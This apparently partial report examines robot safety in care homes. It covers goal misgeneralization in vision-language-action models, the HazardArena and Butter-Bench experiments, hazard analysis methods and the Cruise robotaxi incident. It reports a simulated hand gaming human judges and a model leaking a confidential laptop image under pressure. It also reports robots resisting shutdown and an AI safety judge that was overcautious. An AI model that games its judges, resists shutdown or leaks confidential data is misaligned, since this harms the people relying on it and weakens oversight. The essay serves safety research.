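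Measuring the temperature is also difficult. A sensor in the gripper reads an insulated mug as cool, and a lid hides the liquid from an infrared camera. Capping the temperature at the machine avoids both problems, but it doesn't cover a mug that a visitor has just filled from a kettle. The home therefore also has to restrict which mugs the robot can pick up.

### Forbidden objects and closed doors

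A ban on objects is often too crude. *MADRA* (2025), a study of how AI planners recognize risky instructions, pairs safe and unsafe uses of the same appliance. For example, it is safe to microwave a mug or a potato, but not a sealed can of soda or an egg in its shell. Banning the microwave would prevent both accidents, but it would also rule out the safe uses.

Banning combinations of objects still allows the potato, but it makes the list enormous. The 300 household objects that gave 44,850 pairs earlier give about 4.5 million sets of three, which the list would need in order to cover the lamp, cord and pitcher. Even that list would leave out what happened earlier and who is in the room. Zhu and colleagues use fairly detailed rules, but those rules protect infants from "choking, entanglement, cutting, poisoning, burn, and similar hazards", so an AI model still has to decide which other hazards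 count.

How a ban is enforced also matters. A locked medicine cabinet stays shut even if the robot misidentifies its contents, but a rule against touching medicines works only if the robot recognizes a pill in an unmarked cup. Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, a system that infers safe boundaries from camera images and enforces them. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, and the robot never crossed a correct boundary. If that result is typical, better enforcement will not help much with limits that depend on interpreting the scene.

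Keeping the robot out of some rooms avoids the recognition problem, because a robot that can't open the kitchen door can't reach the stove, but someone else must then bring the tea to the hatch. The resident's own room is harder to close off because the robot is there to help her, and the room may contain a heater, a walking frame and a drawer of old prescriptions.

The better approach is to list what the robot is allowed to touch and physically keep everything else out of its reach. Ten permitted objects make only 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, which a nurse and an engineer could review in an afternoon. They should also check each object against each of 20 residents, which adds 200 combinations. Even cold water needs this check, because a resident who has difficulty swallowing may need thickened drinks.

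Changing the room can help without banning anything. In Alt's closed-loop tests, hazardous actions fell from 40% to 25% when the scene included a safe way to do the job, such as a clear piece of worktop for the knife. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the harm.

Relying on a model's caution also has drawbacks. The two GPT models were among the safest in Alt's tests, but left 20% and 28% of the harmless closed-loop tasks unfinished. Simulator problems caused some of these failures, so the figures probably overstate the effect of caution.

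### Where a bound exists

Limits on force, speed and distance bound the harm from the robot's own body in any task, as long as their assumptions about braking, sensing and balance hold. Bounding every kind of serious harm in a home without knowing the robot's goal takes much more. Physical barriers must restrict the robot to a known set of things it can touch, open, heat or switch on. Somebody must then work out the worst harm it could do with them over a whole day to the people actually there, and judge that harm tolerable. There must also be nobody who depends on the robot for anything urgent.

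| Job | Is there a bound on serious harm that holds for any goal? |
|---|---|
| Carrying clean linen in a closed cart along a staff corridor | Yes, if the cart holds only linen and the robot cannot block a fire exit |
| Taking cool, lidded drinks from a dispenser to named chairs | Yes, if the drinks are safe for everyone within reach and staff still check that residents drink |
| Serving tea at 60 °C in the dining room | Only in part, since a full cup could still burn a resident who cannot react |
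| Bringing medicines from a locked dispenser that counts doses | Only in part, since the robot could give them to the wrong person |
| Cooking, cleaning with chemicals or tidying private rooms | No, because the dangerous combinations have no natural end |

The boundary between these jobs can move without any change to the robot. If a resident's daughter leaves a bag of medicines on the chair where the robot delivers drinks, the robot can reach something nobody has checked.

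## Whether today's robots competently pursue wrong goals

For most household jobs, no limit on harm holds for every goal a robot might have, so it matters how often robots have bad goals. A result counts as competent pursuit of a wrong goal only if the robot can do what it is attempting and keeps bringing about the same unwanted outcome when conditions change. Counting failures doesn't show how often this happens, because dropping a cup doesn't show what a robot was trying to do, and a robot that doesn't carry out a dangerous order may have missed the object.

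By that standard, recent experiments include one fairly clear case, in which robots asked for a different object still fetch the one they usually fetch. Several other results are ambiguous, and many show only clumsiness.

### The gripper and the coin

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They had people compare short videos of its attempts instead of writing a formula for success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. This was specification gaming, because the hand satisfied the judges without grasping anything.

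Experiments on goal misgeneralization followed in 2022. In the best known, researchers trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere in levels the agent had never seen, it often ran past the coin to the end, still jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies. It could not have memorized the moves, so its skill had carried over, but the goal it had learned was to reach the end.

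Both experiments were simulated, and neither agent had to follow instructions. The vision-language-action models (VLAs) in the tests below learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they had no score to game. Those tests can reveal goal misgeneralization, but they don't show how often today's robots game their specifications. The risk of gaming returns if developers later improve a robot by scoring its results.

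### Robots that fetch the usual object

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and VLAs often complete more than 90% of them. However, the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks, with the same instructions and the same objects in slightly different positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot closed its hand on empty air. When the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

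These results mostly show memorized movements, not a robot pursuing the goal of fetching salad dressing. Two of the three models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the researchers moved an object by more than 0.2 units of simulator distance. The newer π0.5 coped with shifts of up to about 0.4 units before its success rate also dropped to zero. A robot whose goal was to get the bottle would reach for it wherever it stood. Most of these failures are therefore incompetence, and force limits work fairly well against the hazard of a hand closing in the wrong place.

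A better test of goals keeps the training scene unchanged and asks for something else the robot could do there. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks for LIBERO's scenes. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues published a similar test that included physical robots. They used six physical scenes, each with six objects, and asked the robot for one other than the usual target.

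| Test | Model | Did what the instruction requested | Did the usual thing instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, simulated | π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| Fang and colleagues, simulated | π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, physical | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, physical | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

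The physical percentages are consistent with 120 trials per model, and a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, although six scenes are a small sample of real-world settings.

Memorized movement can't explain all of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from one group of scenes, average success on the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The robots often had the skill to follow the instruction, but the usual object drew them away. Since π0.5 can follow an object over short distances, it also meets the modest definition of having a goal, at least in scenes that resemble its training. This is the clearest evidence so far of robots competently pursuing a wrong goal, but it is weaker than the evidence from the coin experiment. The coin agent's skill worked in new levels, whereas these robots' skill fails a short way outside the conditions they were trained on.

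The cause seems to be that each training scene usually came with one task, so the robot could infer the task from the scene alone. With no instruction at all, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Instructions matter more when the scene reveals less about the task. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instructions with unrelated sentences, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks where the scene hints at the target, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set where the scene never changes and only the instructions distinguish the tasks.

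Suppose the nurse responds to the scald by telling the robot to use the cup with a lid. If the robot behaves like the ones in these tests, it will take the open cup it has always taken. Examining the model's internal activity might not reveal this problem in advance. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity that accurately identified the object named in the instruction, but that information rarely determined which object the robot reached for. An interpretability researcher who found "cup with a lid" represented in the VLA would therefore have little evidence about which cup it would pick up.

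Fang and colleagues tried a repair that requires no change to the original model. They compute one action with the instruction and another from the camera images alone, then exaggerate the difference:

a = a_image + ω (a_instructed − a_image)

Suppose the images alone would send the hand 10 cm to the left, towards the usual cup, and the instruction reduces this to 8 cm. With ω = 3, the hand goes 4 cm left. It goes right, towards the requested cup, only when ω is greater than 5.

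In simulation, the better version of this method raised π0.5's success on requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completions of the usual task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Wrong completions fell by about 25 percentage points while right ones rose by less than 9, so the main effect was that the robot did the wrong task less often. It still failed at the requested task most of the time. Even so, this is an improvement when the usual task is dangerous, such as handing someone scalding tea. In tests on physical robots, the method raised task success by 17.2% on average.

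### Safe and dangerous versions of the same scene

Fetching the wrong groceries is harmless, but *HazardArena* (April 2026) tests whether robots apply their skills in situations where doing so is dangerous. It uses pairs of simulated scenes with the same layout and nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. The instruction changes to match the target.

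The researchers trained four VLAs on 600 demonstrations, 100 for each of six safe tasks. They then ran each model up to 150 times on the safe version of each task and 150 times on the dangerous version. The dangerous versions included pushing a fork into a power strip, dropping a pill into a drinking glass and microwaving an egg. The table gives averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published rates.

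| Model | Early in training: safe task done | Early in training: dangerous task done | After training: safe task done | After training: dangerous task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 3.8% | 2.2% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| NORA | 4.0% | 3.2% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| π0 | 3.2% | 0.7% | 31.0% | 25.8% |

As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, each model completed dangerous tasks roughly three-quarters to five-sixths as often as safe ones.

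These figures understate the problem because a robot can fail at a dangerous task without having refused it. *HazardArena* therefore also records whether a robot reaches the point just before irreversible harm, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop. The π0 model reached that point in 52% of dangerous runs on average and completed the task in 26%. In the power-strip task, it got that far in 80% of dangerous runs and 78% of safe ones.

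The egg was an exception. π0 completed the safe microwave task 18% of the time and the dangerous one only 7%, and it also started the dangerous one less often. The difference could come from some caution learned in earlier training, or an egg might look and handle differently from the safe food.

The robots were competent by modest standards and the outcomes were harmful, but it is unclear whose goal they were pursuing. A robot that pushes a fork into a power strip on request may be obeying a harmful instruction. Or the instruction may have had little effect, and the robot may have repeated the movement it had learned for that layout, as in the usual-object tests. Both explanations predict much the same behavior in these scenes, but they call for different repairs. Better instruction-following would fix the second problem and could make the first one worse.

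The robots also had no examples of refusing, because every demonstration showed a completed task. The experiment shows that skills carry over to dangerous situations and that restraint doesn't develop without training. It doesn't show that training robots in restraint would fail.

### What the added safety layer caught

*HazardArena* also tests a "Safety Option Layer", which checks each action before the robot gets close to doing harm and can replace it with a command to hold still. One version uses handwritten rules, such as a ban on inserting a metal tool into anything electrically live. The rules stopped every dangerous task and left performance on the safe tasks intact. The setup guaranteed this result, because the researchers wrote the rules for these six tasks and the simulator labels every object. A robot in a real kitchen would have to recognize objects such as forks before it could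 apply the rules.

The other version uses a separate AI model to judge a camera image, the instruction and a short description of the planned action. It did well on electrical and privacy hazards, but it missed every case of property damage and repeatedly allowed the robot to throw a gold ring or an ID card in the trash. It was also overcautious about fire, and sometimes about harmless tasks near a baby.

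If the judge, a general-purpose model, can recognize from one picture that a fork and a power strip are a dangerous combination, then the danger was visible in the scene. The VLA went ahead anyway, so poor perception is unlikely to explain the electrical cases.

The layer would need to block actions differently in the care home. It currently freezes the arm and may also open the gripper, which would spill hot tea on a resident if the robot were holding it over their lap.

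### A planner on wheels

A robot's planner can have wrong goals too. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planners separately by giving six language models control of a wheeled, armless robot that needs no VLA. The robot had to find a delivery, work out which package contained the butter and take it to someone. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while people steering the same robot remotely averaged 95%. All six models date from 2025, so the scores may be a poor guide to the planners available now.

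Some failures were plainly due to incompetence. Models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them the robot had wheels. Sometimes a model had a reasonable goal, to warn people about stairs, but controlled the robot so poorly that it went over the edge while approaching the stairs to photograph them.

Another failure looks more like the tea robot's. One task required the robot to deliver butter, wait until the person had taken it, and return to its charging dock. The models waited properly in only 10% of trials. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then left for the dock six seconds later. It may have treated arriving as delivering, much as the tea robot treats closed fingers as a safe grip. However, the instruction didn't mention waiting, and the models had been told to ask questions only when necessary. The human operators also failed this task a third of the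 time, so it is unclear how much of the models' failure came from wrong goals.

The best-known incident came from a separate attempt to provoke bad behavior. The researchers made the models believe that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for information about a document on an unattended laptop. The document was marked confidential and listed staff who were losing their jobs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, which the Physical AI Safety Institute cites as a sign that a chatbot's restrictions may not hold on a robot.

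Sharrock and colleagues are rightly more cautious. They note that Claude may not have understood that the information was confidential, and its message said the screen showed what looked like an email inbox. If Claude couldn't read the document, the incident shows a privacy risk from cameras on robots but doesn't show whether Claude would willingly leak secrets. GPT-5 declined to share the text on the screen for security reasons. When the user offered to come and close the laptop, it told him exactly where to find it, which would be sensible if he were an honest colleague but would also help a thief.

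### Harmful orders and shutdown

Barez's experiments showed that people can induce robots run by language models to accept harmful instructions. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that some models resisted shutdown in robot tests. This resistance could come from a misguided attempt to finish the task rather than a goal of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced similar behavior in a test without robots to such an attempt, and the resistance disappeared once the instructions stated that shutdown took priority.

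### Sorting the results

The ambiguous results could be sorted with small changes to the experiments.

| Result | Verdict | What would confirm or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand closes on empty air (Zhou and colleagues) | Incompetence | The hand searches for the missing bottle |
| Robot picks up the usual object (Fang and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues) | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal, in familiar scenes | Move the usual object and see whether the hand follows it |
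| VLA completes the dangerous task (*HazardArena*) | Competent, but the source of the goal is unclear | Keep the dangerous scene and give a harmless instruction |
| Robot drives off the stairs (Sharrock and colleagues) | Incompetence | The model keeps choosing stairs after learning that the robot has wheels |
| Robot leaves before anyone takes the butter (Sharrock and colleagues) | Unclear | Tell the model that a delivery counts only when the person has the butter |
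| Robot photographs the laptop (Sharrock and colleagues) | Unclear | Show the model the same picture in a chat and ask whether it is confidential |

### Are robots too clumsy for this to matter?

A skeptic can conclude from these numbers that wrong goals are a problem for later. The best VLA in *HazardArena* completed fewer than a third of the benchmark's safe tasks, and in *LIBERO-PRO* most models failed when an object's position shifted slightly. According to DIGITIMES, Lukas Petersson, who worked on *Butter-Bench*, told TechCrunch that "LLMs are not ready to be robots". Even the Physical AI Safety Institute, which wants more work on misaligned robots, thinks it would currently be easier for a frontier AI system to get people to do a physical task than to do it with a robot.

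The skeptic is right about robots in unfamiliar places. But a care-home robot works in the same kitchen and corridors every day, and its developers would probably train it there. In familiar scenes, the physical robots running GR00T N1.7 picked up the wrong object 91% of the time, so they were not clumsy there. An average over new and difficult tasks hides how capable they are in familiar scenes.

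Some invented numbers show how the balance changes as robots improve. Let s be the share of tasks a robot completes, w the share in which its goal is harmful, and b the share of bungled tasks that hurt someone. If every completed harmful goal does harm, the harm per task is

s w + (1 − s) b

where the first part comes from wrong goals and the second from bungling. Take w = 2% and b = 5%. A robot that completes half its tasks does harm through wrong goals in 1% of them and through bungling in 2.5%, so the skeptic is right to worry more about clumsiness. At 90% reliability, the figures are 1.8% and 0.5%. The two are equal at about 71%.

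With these numbers, total harm per task falls from 3.5% to 2.3% as the robot improves. It would rise only if w were larger than b, as it could be for a robot that serves scalding tea to many residents with tremors. But people will give a more reliable robot more work, and if it does twice as many tasks, it will cause more harm overall.

All this assumes that w stays the same as s rises, and the two readings differ mainly on that assumption. A skeptic can argue that training robots to be reliable will also improve their goals. Large models already recognize most of the dangers in ASIMOV's written questions, so developers may be able to use that knowledge to control how robots move. Results from Fang and colleagues give the skeptic a little support, since π0.5 followed new instructions more often than the two other models, though still rarely.

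*HazardArena* points the other way, because its models did not get better at avoiding dangerous tasks as they became more skilled. The dangerous and safe tasks require very similar movements, so dividing a model's dangerous completions by its safe ones largely removes the effect of clumsiness. During training, this ratio rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 for π0 and from 0.6 to 0.8 for VLA-Adapter, and stayed close to 0.8 for NORA. But no model completed even half the runs of any task, and none had been trained to refuse, so the trend may not continue in robots good enough to sell.

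Measuring the same ratio for successive versions of one physical robot, as its success at ordinary work rises from perhaps 80% to 99%, would distinguish between the two readings. The tests should include dangerous versions of familiar tasks and requests for unusual objects, with the usual ones moved. If the ratio falls towards zero as the robot improves, good goals develop along with reliability, and the skeptic can reasonably leave the problem to ordinary development. If it stays near 0.8, each improvement makes the robot better at doing the wrong thing.

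The experiment is practical. At two minutes a trial, 300 trials of one version would take ten hours. If the robot never completed a wrong task, its true rate of doing so in situations like those tested would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A robot that makes 40 handovers a day would need more testing, because even a rate just below 1% could mean a wrong task every few days.

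## Whether wrong goals can be foreseen and given a probability

Experiments can show how a robot behaves only in situations that somebody thought to test. Advocates of extended hazard analysis want to identify dangerous situations before anyone gets hurt, and engineers with limited time also need to know which ones to address first. It seems partly possible to find the hazards in advance, though the evidence is limited. For a new robot, engineers mostly cannot estimate the probability of a wrong goal the way they can for a worn-out switch.

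### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), who were not part of their group, tested this in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They had three groups of seven students each analyze a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method for each system, with two hours of training in the method and two hours to apply it.

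| Method | Share of all the requirements reported | Share of all the types of requirement reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 min |
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | 33% | 60% | 94 min |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 min |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more safety requirements, so it produced more requirements per hour. However, the students using STPA were beginners, and they missed, on average, 30% of the types of requirement that at least one method found.

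Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of everything to be found. Here each figure is one method's share of what the students reported, so the three add up to 100%. A hazard that all three groups overlooked would not change any figure in the table. The experiment is also small, since each method's averages come from only three group reports.

### Generating hazards automatically

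A robot that takes open-ended instructions has too many possible tasks for a team to analyze one by one. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to generate a list of hazards.

The system starts from a short scenario, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. It picks out the risk factors, here the child and the delivery, and looks them up in a collection of physical attributes written by experts. A child may move sideways suddenly, for example, and a delivery requires a stable load. The language model must then invent an accident caused by one of these factors or by two or three together. In the soup example, the child darts in front of the robot, the robot brakes hard, and the soup sloshes out and scalds the child.

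In the second stage, the system retrieves safety standards, such as ISO 13482, and the robot's hardware limits, then writes a requirement that engineers can test. For the soup, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot. This is a good result because a simple rule to stop as fast as possible would have caused the scald.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. They compared ARGOS with a plain prompt and with a prompt that made the same language model reason through the physics step by step. An AI judge and three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 hazards from 1 to 10. The scores below measure how well each method uncovered rare or hidden risks.

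| Method | AI judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |
| Plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step physical reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |

Human raters also preferred ARGOS, but its lead over the plain prompt shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8. That lead is modest, because their scores varied by more than two points within each method. They disliked the step-by-step prompt because its output was repetitive. For a hot water delivery task, the output described the risk of slipping six times.

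The attributes, such as roses having thorns, seem to account for most of the improvement. In the second stage, which only the AI judge scored, requirements written with safety standards such as ISO 13482 but without the attributes averaged 7.28, slightly below the 7.38 for a plain prompt. The full system averaged 7.97.

### What a quality score leaves out

These scores measure how good the listed hazards are, so they don't show whether any are missing. If ARGOS wrote ten scenarios about serving tea and every reviewer gave all ten a 9, the average would be 9 even if no scenario mentioned the tremor that causes the resident to be scalded.

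ARGOS might well find the tremor, because its starting scenarios include elderly people and hot liquids. That depends on whether the experts' collection connects old age with an unsteady grip. ARGOS would not find the robot's learned goal, "get a cup into her hands fast", because it works from the instruction and the properties of things, and neither contains that goal. As with STPA, an analyst can still identify the unsafe handover without knowing the goal behind it.

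Generating more hazards also creates more work for the people who check them. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to assist experts, not replace them. An expert could review 365 hazards in about 30 hours, at five minutes each. Reviewing one hazard for each of the 4.5 million sets of three household objects would take about 37 working years, at one minute each.

A better test of completeness would count how many past accidents the analysts or the language model can predict without being told about them. The test should include experienced human analysts for comparison, which the ARGOS experiments did not.

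Two teams working separately can also estimate how much they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together they have found 46, so about four are missing. But the estimate assumes that the teams find hazards independently and that every hazard is about equally easy to find. It leaves out any hazard that both teams miss because they share an incomplete description, as could happen with the two York analyses. Two copies of the same language model would be especially likely to miss the same hazards. Agreement between analysts therefore can't prove that a hazard list is complete, though it can reveal some gaps.

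### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car's software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and pull over after a side collision. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was too low and too close for the laser sensors to detect more than her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost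 lane and could have stayed there, but a mislabeled lane edge on its map made the software reject that position.

Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, gives a fuller timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The car stopped again only because the pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

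Engineers had designed the pull-over, and the software performed it because of false information, so the car had not learned a wrong goal. The accident is still a useful test for hazard analysis, because the car competently did something dangerous while every part worked. American regulators called it a defect anyway. In the recall that followed, Cruise said the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

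Any of the methods described earlier could have revealed the hazard.

| Method | Entry that would have revealed the hazard | What the analyst had to think of |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA, applied to functions as well as parts | The collision detector reports the wrong side, so the car pulls over after a frontal impact | What might be in front of the car at that moment |
| Fault tree | "Car drags a person", which requires a person underneath AND a command to move | The accident at the top of the tree |
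| STPA | The software commands the car to move when a person is underneath | A person under the car |
| SOTIF | The laser sensors cannot see a person lying close to the bumper | A person lying there |
| York decision analysis | Real state: person underneath. Believed state: side impact. Choice: pull over | A person underneath as one of the real states |

STPA prompts the analyst most directly, because it makes them ask when a command to move would be dangerous. It also leads to the sensible constraint that, after a collision, the car must not move until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath. This is much the same as one of Koopman's lessons. But every row depends on somebody imagining a person under or just in front of the car, and whether anybody does matters more than the choice of method.

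### What hindsight adds

That table is easy to fill in with hindsight. A full analysis of a driverless taxi might have thousands of entries, and engineers would have had to divide their attention among them. An engineer who multiplied the chances of a hit-and-run, a body hidden from the sensors and an error on the map would have got a probability close to zero.

Cruise staff made a similar argument after the accident. Koopman reports that they called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about the exact sequence, but a person can end up under a car in many other ways, such as falling off a bicycle, tripping at a crossing or being hit by that same car. Hazard analysts have to foresee the dangerous state, which they can do without predicting the events that lead to it.

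Suppose a care home robot is designed to back away from people after any bump, and a resident's sleeve gets caught in its gripper. A designer can write the rule "the robot must not back away while it is attached to somebody" without predicting how the sleeve would get caught.

The public record doesn't show whether Cruise's analysts missed this hazard or found it and considered it too unlikely to matter. Both investigations excluded the company's safety engineering, and Cruise removed parts of Exponent's analysis before publishing it. A better search might have helped if the analysts missed the hazard, but not if they had already found it and ranked it too low.

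### Why a wrong goal has no failure rate like a relay's

Relays, which are electrically operated switches, fail at random through wear, so a manufacturer can run thousands of them until their contacts stick and calculate a failure rate.

A wrong goal doesn't wear out. The tea robot will let go of the cup in front of a shaking hand on its first day and on its thousandth. How often it scalds someone depends on three things:

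scalds per day = risky handovers per day × chance that it lets go × chance of a burn

Suppose the robot makes 40 handovers a day, always lets go, and burns one in ten of the people who can't hold the cup. In a home where one handover in 1,000 is of hot tea to such a person, it scalds somebody about every 250 days. In a home that specializes in Parkinson's disease, where the share might be one in five, the same robot scalds somebody almost every day, a rate 200 times higher.

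Like other systematic faults, a wrong goal is present in every identical robot. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) estimates that 100% of the 950 recalled units had the defect.

A rate still exists for a particular robot in a particular place. After the accident, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At an average speed of 10 mph, which is a guess, that is once every 1 to 10 million hours. A relay-based safety function with a dangerous failure rate in that range would meet PL d, the level that industrial protective stops need. The comparison is rough because PL d is based on failures of a protective function, while Cruise's estimate is for dangerous collisions.

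Cruise could hardly have measured such a rate beforehand. According to Cruise, this was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. The chance of seeing at least one such collision in five million miles was 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and 5% if it was one per 100 million.

### What hours without an accident can show

If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

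e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n

A robot that has worked for 3,000 hours without hurting anyone might still hurt someone as often as once every 1,000 hours, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours needed without a harmful event | One robot, running continuously | 1,000 robots, running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
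| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

A fleet of 1,000 robots could therefore provide evidence for a rate below one in a million hours in about four months. If one harmful event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same fleet needs 198 days in total.

However, the hours only count if the robot could have scalded someone during them, which excludes time spent charging or serving juice. The fleet would make 5 million handovers in those 125 days, but if one in 1,000 is of hot tea to somebody who can't hold it, only 5,000 test the dangerous case. Staff would also have to notice every burn and connect it to the robot.

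Residents would be at risk while the developers gathered the evidence. If the true rate were one injury per million hours, the developers should expect three injuries in 3 million hours, with only a 5% chance of seeing none. They need good reasons to think the robot is much safer than that before they start gathering the evidence.

### Updates and new tasks

This arithmetic holds only if the robot stays the same. If the developers retrain the model every month, 1,000 robots collect about 730,000 hours with each version. The best bound they can get is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and then the count starts again. They would need over 4,000 robots to reach 10⁻⁶ before the next update.

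Discarding all the old evidence would be too strict if the developers changed only the robot's voice. But retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change, so the developers would have to show which old results still apply. They could repeat the tests for known hazards on each version. The main evidence about unrecognized hazards, however, was the accident-free hours, which can't be repeated quickly.

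A new task has a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Suppose a robot with 3 million clean hours of serving drinks starts spending 5% of its time filling hot-water bottles. Its record gives almost no information about that job. If the robot hurt someone once in every 1,000 hours of filling bottles, its overall rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 50 times the bound its record seemed to support.

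### Ranking hazards by severity

Defenders of extended hazard analysis can reply that they don't need a probability for the wrong goal. They can assume that the robot will let go of the cup at the worst moment, and ask how bad the result would be and what would prevent it. One safeguard could be a lock that keeps the gripper closed while the tea is too hot. Under ISO 13849 the lock would need PL e, for the same reasons as a safety function that stops the arm from knocking over a frail resident.

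Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a lock and a thermometer. At PL e, the lock would fail dangerously no more than about once in 10 million hours, even if the robot tried to release scalding tea all day. This is a strong reply wherever a simple device can detect the danger, because engineers can then use the device's failure rate instead of the unknown probability of a wrong goal.

Worst-case severity works less well for ranking every hazard in a home. A grape can choke someone and a misplaced slipper can cause a fall that breaks a hip, so a large share of the hazards would rank equally high. Engineers would still have to choose among them, probably using rough guesses about likelihood. Those guesses are useful for deciding what to work on first, but they shouldn't be a reason to dismiss a hazard. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road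 after the accident partly by calling it an "extremely rare event".

### Starting small

The developers can also limit the robot's use until they have more experience. They might begin with 20 robots that serve lukewarm drinks while staff watch. In 63 days, the robots would operate for a total of about 30,000 hours, which is only enough to show that the rate of harmful events is below 10⁻⁴ per hour. That rate may be acceptable when the drinks are lukewarm and a nurse is nearby.

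Counting near misses would provide more information. If about one in 100 badly timed releases would cause a burn with hot tea, then 30,000 hours without such a release suggest that burns would occur at a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. However, the estimate of one in 100 could be wrong, as could the assumption that the robot handles hot and lukewarm cups alike. The method also works only for near misses that staff know to look for.

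Koopman thinks Cruise gave up one such limit too soon when it removed safety supervisors from its cars, and that earlier incidents had given the company ample warning of this. He thinks a supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. Remote staff were no substitute because, although they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, it was already pulling over.

### Watching the robots after release

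Monitoring can catch hazards that analysts and trials have missed, and robots have one advantage over relays because developers can correct a whole fleet at once. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), Cruise updated the software in its supervised test cars over the air and had to repair its driverless cars before they returned to service. The update is also a new version, so it has no safety record yet.

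Monitoring depends on people reporting what they see. The remote staff saw the collision and the start of the pull-over almost immediately, but Cruise first classified the accident as minor, and its crisis team did not learn of the dragging until early the next morning. By the time the company briefed regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about it. Koopman recounts that Cruise's first written report to NHTSA still left it out.

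Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads until the state suspended its permits 22 days after the accident. If a company kept 1,000 care-home robots running for that long with a flaw that injures someone once in a million hours, the chance of at least one more injury would be about 41%, compared with about 2% if it stopped them within a day.

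## Whether safeguards stay independent of the robot they supervise

A gripper lock that fails once in 10 million hours protects the resident only if it still works when the robot makes a mistake. With ordinary machinery, engineers can usually count on this because the machine doesn't adapt to its safeguards. A press doesn't come down more often when its light curtain stops working, so engineers can estimate the two failure rates separately and multiply the probabilities.

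That calculation may be wrong for a robot run by an AI model, especially if the safeguard is another AI model. Even without any intent on the robot's part, whatever misled the robot's model may also mislead the safeguard's, and a robot that learns from experience may change its behavior because of the safeguard.

### One cause, two failures

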